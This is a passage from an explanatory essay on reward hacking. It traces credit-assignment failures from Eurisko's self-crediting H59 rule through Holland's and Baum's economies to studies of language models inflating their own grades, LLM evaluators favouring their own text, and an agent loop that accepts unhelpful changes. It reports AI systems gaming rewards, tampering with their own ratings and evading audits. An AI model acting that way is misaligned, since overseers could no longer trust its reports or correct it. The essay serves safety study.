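Lenat describes a second bug that he found even stranger. During what he calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko created a heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was also machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete.

The second rule could have done more damage than H59, since it could have erased everything the program had learned about how to learn. But it claimed no credit, and it applied to itself, so it deleted itself when it acted. H59 lasted because its Worth rose the more it acted. The second rule's removal was partly luck, because if Eurisko had started with other heuristics, the rule might have destroyed many good ones before deleting itself, and a version that exempted itself would have survived.

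Eurisko's ordinary methods caught another rule that seemed relevant more often than it was. A successful heuristic called H12 applied only when several conditions were all met. Another heuristic suggested generalising it, so Eurisko made a copy that required only one of the conditions. The copy passed the initial check for possible relevance far more often, but it passed a slower, more careful test of actual relevance no more often than H12 had. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. It gave each new rule only some chance of being followed, and eventually kept two.

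The copy of H12 overstated its relevance, much as H59 overstated its discoveries. Eurisko corrected the copy because it had a second measure that the overstatement did not affect. It apparently had no such check on whether a rule listed as a discoverer had discovered anything.

### How good is the evidence?

The story of H59 comes from Lenat, who built the program. He tells it in one paragraph of his paper and prints neither the rule nor a record of the run. Johnson tells the story too, but he had interviewed Lenat and drew on the paper, so his article doesn't independently confirm it. The accounts also differ in their details. In Johnson's version, the rule searches the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and puts its own name in their MyCreator slots. In a later summary by Alex_Altair and Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg on the Alignment Forum, the rule names itself as the creator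 of other useful heuristics, which would make the program use it more often. Lenat mentions conjectures and a list of discoverers, and doesn't say how often H59 ran after its Worth rose.

There are still reasons to believe the account. It describes an embarrassing fault, and the mechanism follows directly from a design that Lenat explains at length. The program also had a record of finding loopholes. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat wanted this in the tournament, where the aim was to win under the published rules, but H59 exploited a loophole in Eurisko's own scoring.

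For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this, because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer searched an archive of Stanford's old computer files for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis. The search turned up both AM and Eurisko, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The files were password-protected while Lenat was alive.

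Eurisko's code now runs in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the programming environment that Lenat used. The repository *EURISKO*, maintained by seveno4, gives instructions for starting it, and *What people are saying*, a page of the Medley Interlisp project, mentions a video of it running. There appears to be no published report of H59 or anything like it emerging again.

That silence is weak evidence against the story. Eurisko's discoveries depended on its starting concepts, on partly random changes and on Lenat's own interventions. Lenat also did much of the work on Xerox machines whose contents may differ from the files at Stanford. Reading the recovered code would be a more practical test, since it should show whether an ordinary heuristic can write to a list of discoverers and whether a name on that list raises the heuristic's Worth. If both are true, H59 was possible, even if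 no later run produces it.

### Paying the rule that came before

The computer scientist John Holland took a different approach to credit assignment in his classifier systems, which he developed from the 1970s onwards. Each rule in these systems responds to certain messages by posting a message of its own or taking an action. Each rule also has a strength, which works like a bank balance. Rules that match the current messages bid a fraction of their strength for the right to respond, and stronger rules usually win.

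Holland's method for dividing the credit is called the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who passed buckets of water towards a fire. A winning rule pays its bid to the rule whose message triggered it. Only the last rule in the chain receives the reward from outside, but it pays the rule before it, which pays the one before that. The scheme is local, like Bill's rewards to Charles in Minsky's example, and nobody has to work out what each rule contributed to the final result.

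A robot might have three rules: one turns it towards a door, one walks it there and one opens the door. Opening the door earns 20 points. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. The turning rule gives up its bid in exchange for the signal that starts the chain, and those points leave the system.

| Attempt | Turning rule | Walking rule | Opening rule |
|---|---|---|---|
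| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |
| Long run | 200 | 200 | 200 |

On the first attempt, the opening rule gives up 10 points and receives 20, so it gains 10. The other two rules each give up 10 and receive 10. On the second attempt, the opening rule bids 11 because it is stronger, so the walking rule gains 1. The turning rule first gains on the third attempt. Credit moves back one rule per attempt, and the rules keep gaining strength until each reaches 200 and passes on all 20 points.

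We can now add an idle rule. Like the walking rule, it responds to the turning rule's message and posts a message meaning "the robot is at the door", but it doesn't move the robot. The opening rule must now split the points it passes back between the walking rule and the idle rule. If it splits them equally, each receives 10 points and has a strength of 100 in the long run. The bucket brigade therefore gives both rules the same credit, even though the robot would open the door just as often without the idle rule and would never reach it without the walking rule.

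If there were nine idle rules, the walking rule would get only 2 of the 20 points and its strength would fall to 20. Such a low strength is dangerous because Holland's systems also used a genetic algorithm, which replaced weak rules with new ones bred from strong rules. If the algorithm deleted the walking rule, the idle rules would still signal that the robot was at the door. The opening rule would continue to pass them some of its accumulated strength for a while, although no more rewards came in. The idle rules would eventually weaken too, but the system would already have lost the rule it needed.

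The designer could deduct 20 points from the opening rule but credit 20 to each rule whose message it used. With one idle rule, the walking rule would then get its full 20 points and keep a strength of 200. But the idle rule would too, and each attempt would create 20 points out of nothing. No useful rule would lose out, so the problem wouldn't show in the balances. H59 may have worked like this, since Lenat doesn't mention the real discoverers losing credit when another name joined the list.

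### Baum's economy of programs

Eric Baum, a computer scientist who worked on the problem in the 1990s, thought Holland was right to use an economy but had left out some of the rules that make economies work. His own system, named the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, enforced two principles. Under the first, property rights, one agent owns the whole problem at any moment, and only the owner may act on it and collect the proceeds. Under the second, conservation of money, one agent must pay whatever another receives from it, and new money comes only from rewards for solving problems.

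The main test was a puzzle in which the system moved coloured blocks one at a time to copy a target stack. The agents were small programs that bid in an auction before each move. The highest bidder paid the current owner, made its move and then sold the problem in the next auction. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and successful ones produced new ones.

An agent in such a system profits if it makes the problem more valuable. Suppose one agent buys a half-finished puzzle for 5, places a block and sells the puzzle for 12 to an agent that can finish it and collect a reward of 20. The first agent earns 7 and the second earns 8. To come between them, an idle agent would have to outbid the finisher, perhaps with 13. Since it would leave the blocks as they were, the finisher would still pay only 12, and the idle agent would lose 1. It cannot profit just from being next to a useful agent,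 because it has to pay for the position.

This protection depends on both principles. According to Baum, agents in a system that breaks them can make money without helping to solve the problem, and evolution then favours those agents. For example, if every seller received a 10 percent bonus, money would not be conserved, and two idle agents could profit by selling the same puzzle back and forth for 10 points. The buyer would pay 10 and the seller would receive 11, so after each had sold once, both would be 1 point richer without having moved a block.

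Without property rights, the result is a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gets the full benefit of using it but bears only part of the harm. If four agents share a reward of 20 because they were all active, one that did nothing useful still collects 5. An agent that knocks over a nearly finished stack also bears only a quarter of the loss. Baum believed that such problems helped to explain why classifier systems struggled to maintain long chains of rules, since several rules could be active at once and share the payments.

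Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that their system solved almost all random puzzles with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight. They made the comparison themselves. The result shows that a large population of selfish programs can divide credit well enough to produce long sequences of useful moves, but it doesn't show how much each principle contributed.

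The two principles protect the payments between agents but not the reward from outside. If an agent found a way to make the machine register an unsolved puzzle as solved, the auctions would assign its move a very high value and reward the agents that led up to it. The scoring of the puzzle therefore has to be out of the agents' reach, just as Lenat meant to keep his protected code out of reach of his heuristics.

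In all these failures, the system gave credit for something that usually accompanied useful work but that one of its parts could produce without doing the work. H59 could write its name on a list, and the robot's idle rule could post the walking rule's message. The Hayek machine made this unprofitable by charging each agent for its place in the sequence, so an agent kept only the value it added.

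## When does inflating the score pay better than doing the work?

An idle agent in Baum's system lost money because it had to pay for its place in the sequence, but a language model that grades its own summaries can raise its grade without penalty. Africa and Ting prove that an agent in this position that only maximises its reward should inflate its score every time. Each assumption in their proof points to something a designer could change.

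### Why a reward maximiser would always inflate

The agent in the proof can't see the true state of the world. It gets an observation, and its reward depends only on that observation. For example, a cleaning robot might be rewarded for how clean the floor looks on its camera, although its owner wants the floor to be clean.

Most of the robot's actions change the picture only by changing the floor. Sweeping, for example, improves the picture by removing dirt. Africa and Ting call these task-focused actions. The robot might also be able to change the picture directly, for instance by sticking a photograph of a clean floor over the lens.

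Rewards range from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the agent can manipulate the observation in every state it might reach, that doing so earns a reward of 1 whatever the state of the world, and that task-focused actions earn at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1.

The agent may count later rewards for less than immediate ones. If the discount factor is γ, a reward of 1 is worth γ when it comes one step later, γ² when it comes two steps later, and so on. An agent that manipulates at every step therefore collects

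1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No strategy can be worth more than manipulating from the start, because 1 is the highest reward available at any step. If the agent does honest work for one step, that step is worth at most *r*, and everything afterwards is worth at most γ/(1 − γ), the value of manipulating from then on. Manipulating straight away is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*.

Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, manipulation earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always manipulating yields a total of 10, and always working yields 7. Working once and manipulating from then on yields 0.7 + 9 = 9.7, so a single honest step reduces the agent's total by 0.3. That loss is the same for any discount factor. Even an agent that ignored the future would manipulate, because the reward arrives immediately.

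Africa and Ting then turn self-grading into a decision problem of this kind. The state is the prompt and the conversation so far. The model's action is an answer and a grade for that answer. The grade is the reward, so the model chooses its own observation. If its answers deserve 0.7 on average, grading them honestly earns it an average of 0.3 less per answer than grading every answer 1.

The proof predicts that the agent will report a false grade, but not that its answer will be bad, because a grade of 1 earns the full reward either way. If the computing time for a careful summary reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, the agent does best to skip that work and still claim a 1. If there is no such reduction, the reward gives the agent no reason to write either well or badly.

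The proof also describes the best strategy, which training may not find. Many training methods strengthen whatever a model did just before an unusually high reward, so a robot that never happened to cover its camera would never learn to do it. A model that grades itself has little of this protection, because it has to write a grade after every answer. If its grades average 0.7 and it occasionally writes a 1, each 1 earns 0.3 more than usual, and training makes the model more likely to write another. This can happen even if the model doesn't want reward or know how its training works.

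### When inflation has a price

The proof assumes that inflating the score takes no effort, is always possible and is never detected. Self-grading comes close to meeting the first two conditions, since a 1 takes no more effort to write than a 0.7 and the model can write it after any answer. Other kinds of manipulation can take a lot of effort. If the effort of each manipulation took 0.4 off the reward of the agent in the example, the agent would be left with 0.6 and would do better to work.

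An agent may also have to spend several steps earning nothing, perhaps while it looks for a password, before it can manipulate its reward permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would give up three steps of reward for this but not four. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up as many as 35. A more patient agent will therefore accept a much longer preparation, although patience made no difference when the agent could inflate its score immediately and without giving up any reward.

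Detection changes the calculation too. Suppose an honest report earns *r* and an inflated one earns 1 if nobody notices. An auditor catches an inflated report with probability *p*, and the agent then gets nothing for the report and pays a penalty *F*. The inflated report is worth (1 − *p*) − *pF* on average. This is more than *r* when

*p* < (1 − *r*)/(1 + *F*).

With a reward of 0.7 for honest work and a penalty of 1 for getting caught, inflating the score has a higher expected reward than doing the work as long as the chance of detection is below 15 percent. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers that threshold to 5 percent. The table also gives the threshold for easier and harder tasks.

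| Honest reward | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 13% |

An auditor could also exclude the agent permanently after catching it once. If an excluded agent earns nothing more, the agent with an honest reward of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.9 should inflate only if the chance of detection is below about 4 percent per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.4 percent, because the agent has more future reward to lose. A more patient agent is therefore more willing to work towards control of its score, but easier to deter once it has that control.

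These thresholds assume that the agent has accurate odds of detection. A model in training learns those odds from its own rewards, which can be misleading when detection is rare. If the auditor catches 5 percent of inflated reports, there is a 36 percent chance that the first 20 all go unpunished. By then, training may have led the model to inflate scores routinely, and later penalties have to undo that.

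### Why hard and ambiguous tasks tempt more

The gain from inflation is 1 − *r*, so it grows as the honest score falls. A model that solves 95 percent of its problems gains 0.05 per problem by claiming a perfect score, and one that solves 20 percent gains 0.8. A model that never made mistakes would gain nothing, because its honest score would already be 1.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity has a similar effect. In their experiments, inflation was greatest for summaries, which have no single correct answer. They guess that honest work on such tasks has a lower expected score, so a guaranteed 1 becomes attractive earlier in training.

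Ambiguity, unlike difficulty, also makes inflation harder to detect. A model may get a hard sum wrong, but anyone with a calculator can check the answer. Suppose an auditor examines one report in five. If the reports are about sums, the auditor recognises every false claim, so the chance of detection is 20 percent. If they are about summaries, the auditor may recognise only half, and the chance falls to 10 percent. With an honest reward of 0.7 and a penalty of 1, the threshold for deterrence is 15 percent, so the same audit deters inflation on sums but not on summaries.

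Harsher penalties are an imperfect solution, because an auditor who struggles to recognise false claims will probably punish some honest ones too. With a penalty of 5, an agent gains by inflating its score if the chance of detection is below 5 percent. If the auditor also wrongly punishes 3 percent of honest reports, honesty becomes less rewarding and that threshold rises to about 8 percent.

Punishment deters inflation only to the extent that the auditor can recognise it. If the auditor can't tell inflated reports from honest ones at all, it punishes both equally often. The penalty then cancels out of the comparison, and inflation is better by (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

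### The economists' version

A related problem arises in employment contracts. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees with several tasks shift their effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. If a school pays its teachers by test results, for example, they may spend more time on the tested material and less on encouraging curiosity. This can happen even if the test is accurate and the teachers falsify nothing.

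Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this multitask model to AI. They treat the quality of an AI's work as a list of dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and assume that an evaluation covers only some of them. The AI divides a limited amount of computing among the dimensions. It acts as if it gave a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the evaluation and the rest to what the designer really wants.

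Suppose an assistant has 100 units of computing time to divide between accuracy and clarity. The designer values them equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the time spent on it. The best division is 50 units each, but the evaluation measures only accuracy. If λ is 0.5, accuracy keeps its full weight and clarity gets half that weight, so the assistant spends 80 units on accuracy and 20 on clarity. Total quality falls by 5 percent. If λ is 0.9, clarity gets one unit and total quality falls by 23 percent.

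Wang and Huang define a dimension's distortion index as the weight it gets in practice divided by the weight it deserves. In the first case above, the index is 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. An index above 1 means the AI puts too much effort into that dimension. They use the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If human raters find it hard to tell a pleasing mistake from an unwelcome truth, the evaluation will overweight user satisfaction, and so will the model. In principle, a designer could calculate the index before releasing a model, but only for dimensions that someone has listed and assigned a value.

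We can add inflation to the example as a third activity that does nothing for the designer but raises the evaluation as effectively as accuracy does. With λ at 0.5, the assistant would spend about 67 units on accuracy, 17 on clarity and 17 on raising its score. Total quality would fall by 13 percent instead of 5. This example goes beyond Wang and Huang's model, which requires every dimension to be worth something to the designer, but it shows how inflation that takes effort draws resources away from the task. Writing a higher self-grade takes no effort, so it does harm by removing the reason to do good work.

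#### How much follows from the axioms?

Wang and Huang say that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation, and that nobody working on the problem should be able to deny the axioms behind this claim. The first four axioms are modest: quality has several dimensions, an evaluation measures only some of them, the AI responds to evaluation, and its resources are limited. From these they derive that the AI will neglect the unmeasured dimensions and produce worse work than it could.

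The derivation needs two assumptions beyond the axioms. The first, which Wang and Huang state separately, is that the AI must behave as if it maximised a weighted sum like the one described above. The second is in their formula, which gives the unmeasured dimensions no weight in the evaluation. This doesn't follow from the evaluation having fewer dimensions than the work. For example, a reader could judge an answer as a whole, give accuracy and clarity equal credit and return a single number. The assistant would maximise that number by dividing its time equally between the two, which is what the designer wants.

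They anticipate this objection and reply that a single score lets the AI improve in only one direction. But in their model the designer's goal is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, so one direction is enough if the score follows that goal closely. Real evaluators rarely get every weight right, so some distortion is very likely, but this is a judgement about evaluators that the axioms don't prove.

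A fifth axiom supports the claim that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, such as web browsers and code editors. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, since the AI must correctly use one tool's output in another. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools, but 10 percent with 100.

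Wang and Huang's conclusion that coverage falls does follow, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Their further claim that the severity of reward hacking increases without bound is less secure, because they count dimensions without considering how much each one matters. If the evaluated 10 percent accounted for nearly all the value of the work, the loss could remain small. Their earlier result shows that neglecting unmeasured dimensions causes some loss, but not that the loss must grow with the proportion left unmeasured.

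Both results assume that the AI treats its evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang discuss an AI that weakens its own evaluation, for instance by producing work too complicated to check, and suggest that this becomes worthwhile above some level of capability. A weak system gains so much from better work that it puts all its effort there, while a strong one gains less from each extra unit of work and may gain more by making itself harder to evaluate. They call this a conjecture and say that the proof is incomplete. Inflating a self-score may not require any such level of capability, because even a weak model can give itself a score of 1.

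### Can one part of an agent fool the rest?

So far we have treated the agent as a unit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats an agent as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. One part might then inflate a score in a way that harms the others, even if the agent as a whole has a sound goal.

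A household robot might have separate modules that suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results and choose a plan. The choosing module only has to pick the plan with the highest rating. But if it became very good at predicting ratings, it might find that it could get higher ones by altering the rating module. It would then have a reason to prevent anyone from repairing the rating module. The robot would be wireheading, even though its designers gave it goals about the house and no reward signal.

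Whether the agent would tamper with its ratings depends on what its choosing module maximises. Suppose ratings go up to 10, and a day of tidying is rated 7. A day spent altering the rating module would be rated only 2, because the module is still intact that day and the house stays untidy. Every later day would be rated 10, whatever the agent did. A choosing module that maximises today's rating would choose tidying. One that maximises the sum of today's and all later ratings, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, would choose tampering, because that sum is 92 for tampering and 70 for tidying every day.

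The worry therefore assumes that the module acts to raise its later ratings, and a designer has little reason to build it that way. Training could reward the module only for the quality of its current decision. The other modules would be no more dangerous. Even if more memory would improve the predicting module's predictions, a plan to obtain it would still need a good rating, like any other plan.

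MONA, which David Lindner discusses in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), is a practical method that resembles this. It trains an AI on each step separately. The reward for a step combines its immediate result with a human judgement of whether it makes sense in the long term. The AI can still learn long-term plans, but only those that people understand and approve of. Nobody would knowingly approve three steps spent looking for the password to the reward system, and the high rewards that came later would not count toward those steps.

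This kind of training doesn't help if a module can raise the current plan's rating. The module that suggests plans might learn to hide their faults when describing them, and it would benefit immediately. A self-grading model could also benefit immediately from inflating its score, and Africa and Ting's proof holds even for an agent with no interest in the future. The designer must also avoid reintroducing later ratings through selection. If a company trained many copies of the choosing module on daily decisions but kept the copy with the highest monthly total, it would favour any copy that happened to tamper early.

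#### Yudkowsky's case for the whole system

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky expects a system that judges every action by its top goal to reject an inflated subgoal. Suppose the system can reach its goal through subgoal A, with a 90 percent chance of success, or subgoal B, with a 95 percent chance. If it raised its estimate for A to 100 percent, it would choose A, and its real chance of success would fall from 95 to 90 percent. A system that foresaw this would leave the estimate unchanged.

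Yudkowsky also disputes the broader claim that any mind will come to care more about its signal of success than about success itself. He asks why an AI that came to value a counter of its achieved goals wouldn't go on to value the mere belief that the counter was high, and where this would stop. His main reply is that an AI compares possible futures using its current goals. If it foresees a future in which its counter is full but its goals are neglected, it will regard that future as a malfunction and try to prevent it.

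Tomasik (2014) reaches a similar conclusion, though he calls the argument speculative. He suggests that many agents may avoid wireheading because they are either too simple to discover how or intelligent enough to see that it would frustrate their present goals. This leaves a dangerous middle range of agents that can discover how to wirehead but can't foresee its effects.

Yudkowsky's argument has the same gap because it relies on the system's foresight. For systems that can't look far enough ahead, he proposes a simple ban on any change that refers directly to the goal system. He compares the ban to the protected code that Lenat added to Eurisko. The difference is that the AI would follow the ban because its programmers had told it that such changes were probably harmful. He also accepts that bad habits in the decisions that modify an AI's goals could cause a catastrophic failure.

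His argument also requires that subgoals have value only as steps towards the top goal. Designers can break this rule by accident when they reward progress. Suppose a robot earns 20 points for opening a door, which ends the task. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step the robot spends beside the door, since a robot that gets there usually goes on to open it. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing beside the door forever is worth 30 points, while opening it immediately is worth at most 23. The robot therefore has good reason to stand still, because the subgoal is now a goal in its own right. Yudkowsky also warns that a designer who gives an AI a subgoal as its main goal leaves out the reasons for wanting it.

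### Where each argument applies

Yudkowsky asked where the substitution would stop. In reinforcement learning, it stops at the number used in the training formula, because training favours whatever raises that number. Beliefs about the number matter only if they change what the system does. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) draws the line in the same place. It discusses a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to alter what it observes. Ring and Orseau show that a reinforcement learner will choose the box when this raises its observed reward. Hibbard notes that agents without a reward signal have no exact equivalent of the rat's lever.

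Whether an agent gains more by inflating its score than by doing the work depends partly on how it uses its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats its reward as evidence about what it ought to value. A reward the agent has arranged for itself is poor evidence, just as a pupil learns nothing about his essay from a mark he wrote on it. To remove the incentive to manipulate the signal, they also constrain the agent's actions. They define this constraint through the agent's beliefs, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions in advance. Training for most language models instead strengthens the behaviour that preceded high rewards.

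Systems that keep or fund their parts according to a score are even further from Yudkowsky's picture. Eurisko raised H59's Worth when H59 put its name on other rules' discoveries, without first comparing the effect with a top-level goal. The budget rule in the model of attention and solving had no goal at all. A part of such a system can gain from inflation without foresight or aiming for future ratings, so training it to optimize only for the present decision would not be enough. The operator has to correct the score or stop using it to decide which parts to keep or fund.

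Yudkowsky's premises fit a program that plans towards a fixed goal, such as a chess program searching for a winning move. It might choose a bad move because it misjudges a position, but it has no reason to change how it judges positions, and no legal move would let it do so. A chess program is therefore a weak test of his argument, which is about systems that can rewrite themselves but choose not to. Eurisko could rewrite itself, but it couldn't predict the consequences well enough to decide against it.

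Many current AI agents combine these arrangements. An assistant built on a language model may plan several days of work towards a goal its user described. If it considers falsifying a progress report, it can compare that step with the goal and reject it, as Yudkowsky would expect. But training by reward shaped the model that makes the comparison. If false reports earned high rewards during training, the assistant may have learned to treat them as part of the job, and planning more carefully would not correct the mistake.

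## Do language models inflate scores they give themselves?

The proof about self-grading describes the best strategy for an agent that only maximises reward, but training doesn't always find the best strategy. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to grade their own work, and both inflated their grades when the grades became their reward. Models can also overrate their work when no reward depends on the rating, though for different reasons.

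### Training a model on its own grades

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The first two tasks have right answers. For the summaries, Africa and Ting used ROUGE, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

Each model trained on each task under three conditions:

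| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The outside measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. The name "Honest" is slightly misleading, since that condition only removes the reward for a high grade and doesn't reward an accurate one.

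Training lasted 500 rounds, taking each model through the same 100 examples five times. After every round, the training method compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards. The model became more likely to repeat what it had just done if the reward was above that average, and less likely if it was below. In the two conditions with grades, the method adjusted the answer and the grade together.

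If the running average is 0.7 and the model gives a poor summary a 1, the reward is 0.3 above average, so training makes both the poor summary and the high grade more likely. The average then moves a tenth of the way towards the new reward, to 0.73. As high grades become routine, the average approaches 1 and each high grade has less effect on training. Once every grade is 1, the reward always equals the average and training no longer teaches the model anything, whether its summaries are good or bad.

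Llama's results on summaries follow this pattern. Under Control, its reward and accuracy both settled at about 0.20. Under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05.

Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. Linking the grade to the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37, and the other 0.55 appeared without any incentive to inflate.

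That 0.37 probably reflects both exaggerated grades and worse summaries. If accuracy under Honest was about 0.20, as it was under Control, grades under Honest must have averaged about 0.75. Coupling would then have raised grades by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15, though this is only a rough reconstruction.

On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest, so nearly all of it came from the coupling. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the sums right. Africa and Ting conclude that wireheading and learning can happen together, and that more capable models may treat them as two separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could add small numbers before the experiment, and Selfgrade neither rewarded nor penalised correct answers.

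#### Does ambiguity make models inflate more?

Africa and Ting think inflation was worse on summaries because they are harder to judge. The figures don't establish this, because a grade can't be higher than 1. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 on reviews can overrate itself by at most 0.2 on average, while one with an accuracy of 0.05 can overrate itself by up to 0.95. A model that gave itself full marks for everything would show little inflation on reviews and a great deal on summaries, even if the difficulty of judging them made no difference.

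An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a task that is hard but easy to check, such as multiplying long numbers. If a model did badly at multiplication and inflated its grades as much as it did for summaries, low accuracy would be enough to explain the pattern. If it inflated its multiplication grades less, ambiguity would probably matter too.

The summary scores are also hard to interpret, because ROUGE counts shared words. "The firm cut 500 jobs" and "Five hundred workers lost their positions" mean much the same but share no words. A summary with an accuracy of 0.20 may therefore still be decent, and a model that gives it 0.75 may be less overconfident than the gap of 0.55 implies. The difference of 0.37 between the conditions is more reliable, because both use the same measure.

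The experiment also made inflation unusually easy, since the model only had to write a higher number. Africa and Ting note that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades without any direct reward, for example because it expects good grades to affect whether its developer releases it, but their experiment doesn't test this.

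### Models that review their own drafts

Many systems ask a model to evaluate its own work but don't train it on the result. The model might write a draft, criticise it and revise it several times. Because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, it can't learn to give itself higher grades the way Llama did. But its ratings can still drift away from the actual quality of its work.

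*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) tested this by having a language model edit essays in response to ratings and comments from an evaluator that used the same underlying model. The ratings rose over successive revisions, while the quality of the essays, as judged by people, stayed the same or fell. This is closer to gaming than wireheading, because the model changed the essays and not the ratings themselves. The editor and evaluator were likely to share the same blind spots because they used the same model.

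*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often distinguish their own text from text by people or other models. Training models to do this better increased their preference for their own text roughly in proportion. This self-preference is a problem for any system in which a model compares its own answer with someone else's.

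Later work partly corrects that picture, since a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Much of the self-preference in strong models was justified.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while a rival gets 60 right. Both are right on 50 questions, only the model is right on 30, and only the rival is right on 10. A perfect judge would prefer the model's answer on 30 of the 40 questions that only one of them got right, so a self-preference rate of 75 percent on those questions is not evidence of bias. If the model chose its own answer on 36 of the 40, at least six of those choices would be wrong.

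Chen and colleagues did find this harmful kind of bias, mainly when the model's own answer was wrong. Strong models were wrong less often than weak ones, but they were more biased when they were wrong. Having a model reason at length before judging reduced the bias. Self-preference is therefore weaker evidence of inflation than it first appeared, but models are still poor judges of their own mistakes, which are what a reviewer most needs to find.

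#### When agreement becomes the reward

Some developers train a model on its own judgement without asking it for a grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem many times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded the answers that matched it.

Training on these rewards initially improved the model about as much as training on the true answers did. If six of a model's ten attempts give the answer 42 and the others are scattered, 42 is probably right, and rewarding it teaches the model to make fewer slips. With longer training, however, the method began to favour confident but wrong answers. If all ten attempts give the answer 7, they all earn the full reward, even if 7 has nothing to do with the problem.

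The model never writes its own grade here, but its answers determine the grade. Agreement among its answers was a useful measure of correctness as long as the model was trying different lines of reasoning. Training weakened this connection by rewarding agreement itself. Africa and Ting's models could inflate their scores from the first round, but this method produced real progress before it failed, so a short trial might miss the problem.

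### An agent that judges its own progress

An AI agent that works for hours or weeks has to decide repeatedly whether its last step helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much it matters who decides. They gave an agent a small website and asked it to increase the number of visitors who signed up. In each cycle, the agent changed the site and an evaluator accepted or rejected the change. Rejected changes were undone.

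The visitors were simulated, and their chance of signing up depended on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps in the process and whether there was a clear prompt to sign up. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. Before every run, the researchers had the agent try to fetch a secret string from the simulator's side and confirmed that it failed.

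The agent and the task were the same in every run, but the evaluator was one of three. The first accepted a change if the agent said it was an improvement. The second was a stronger language model that read the whole site, the latest changes and its own earlier decisions. It was instructed to demand evidence and reject changes by default, and warned that plausible decoration could put visitors off. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator was used in three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of about 33 sign-ups.

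| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups (average) | Final sign-ups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 of 18 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger language model | 9 of 18 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 8 of 18 | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 30 of its changes did not increase sign-ups, so its claims were useless for telling good changes from bad ones. They are weaker evidence that it inflated its score, because an agent told to improve a site will propose changes it expects to work, and it might have been sincere every time. The system mistakenly treated the agent's hopes for each change as measurements of the change's effect.

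In one run, the agent counted six improvements in a row, even though sign-ups fell towards the end. It first removed two unnecessary steps, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 47. Rewriting the landing page raised them to 95, and removing another step raised them to 104. The agent then added praise from customers, an email box and a named testimonial, which are all common ways to improve a website, but sign-ups fell to 91.

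#### Why a better judge was not enough

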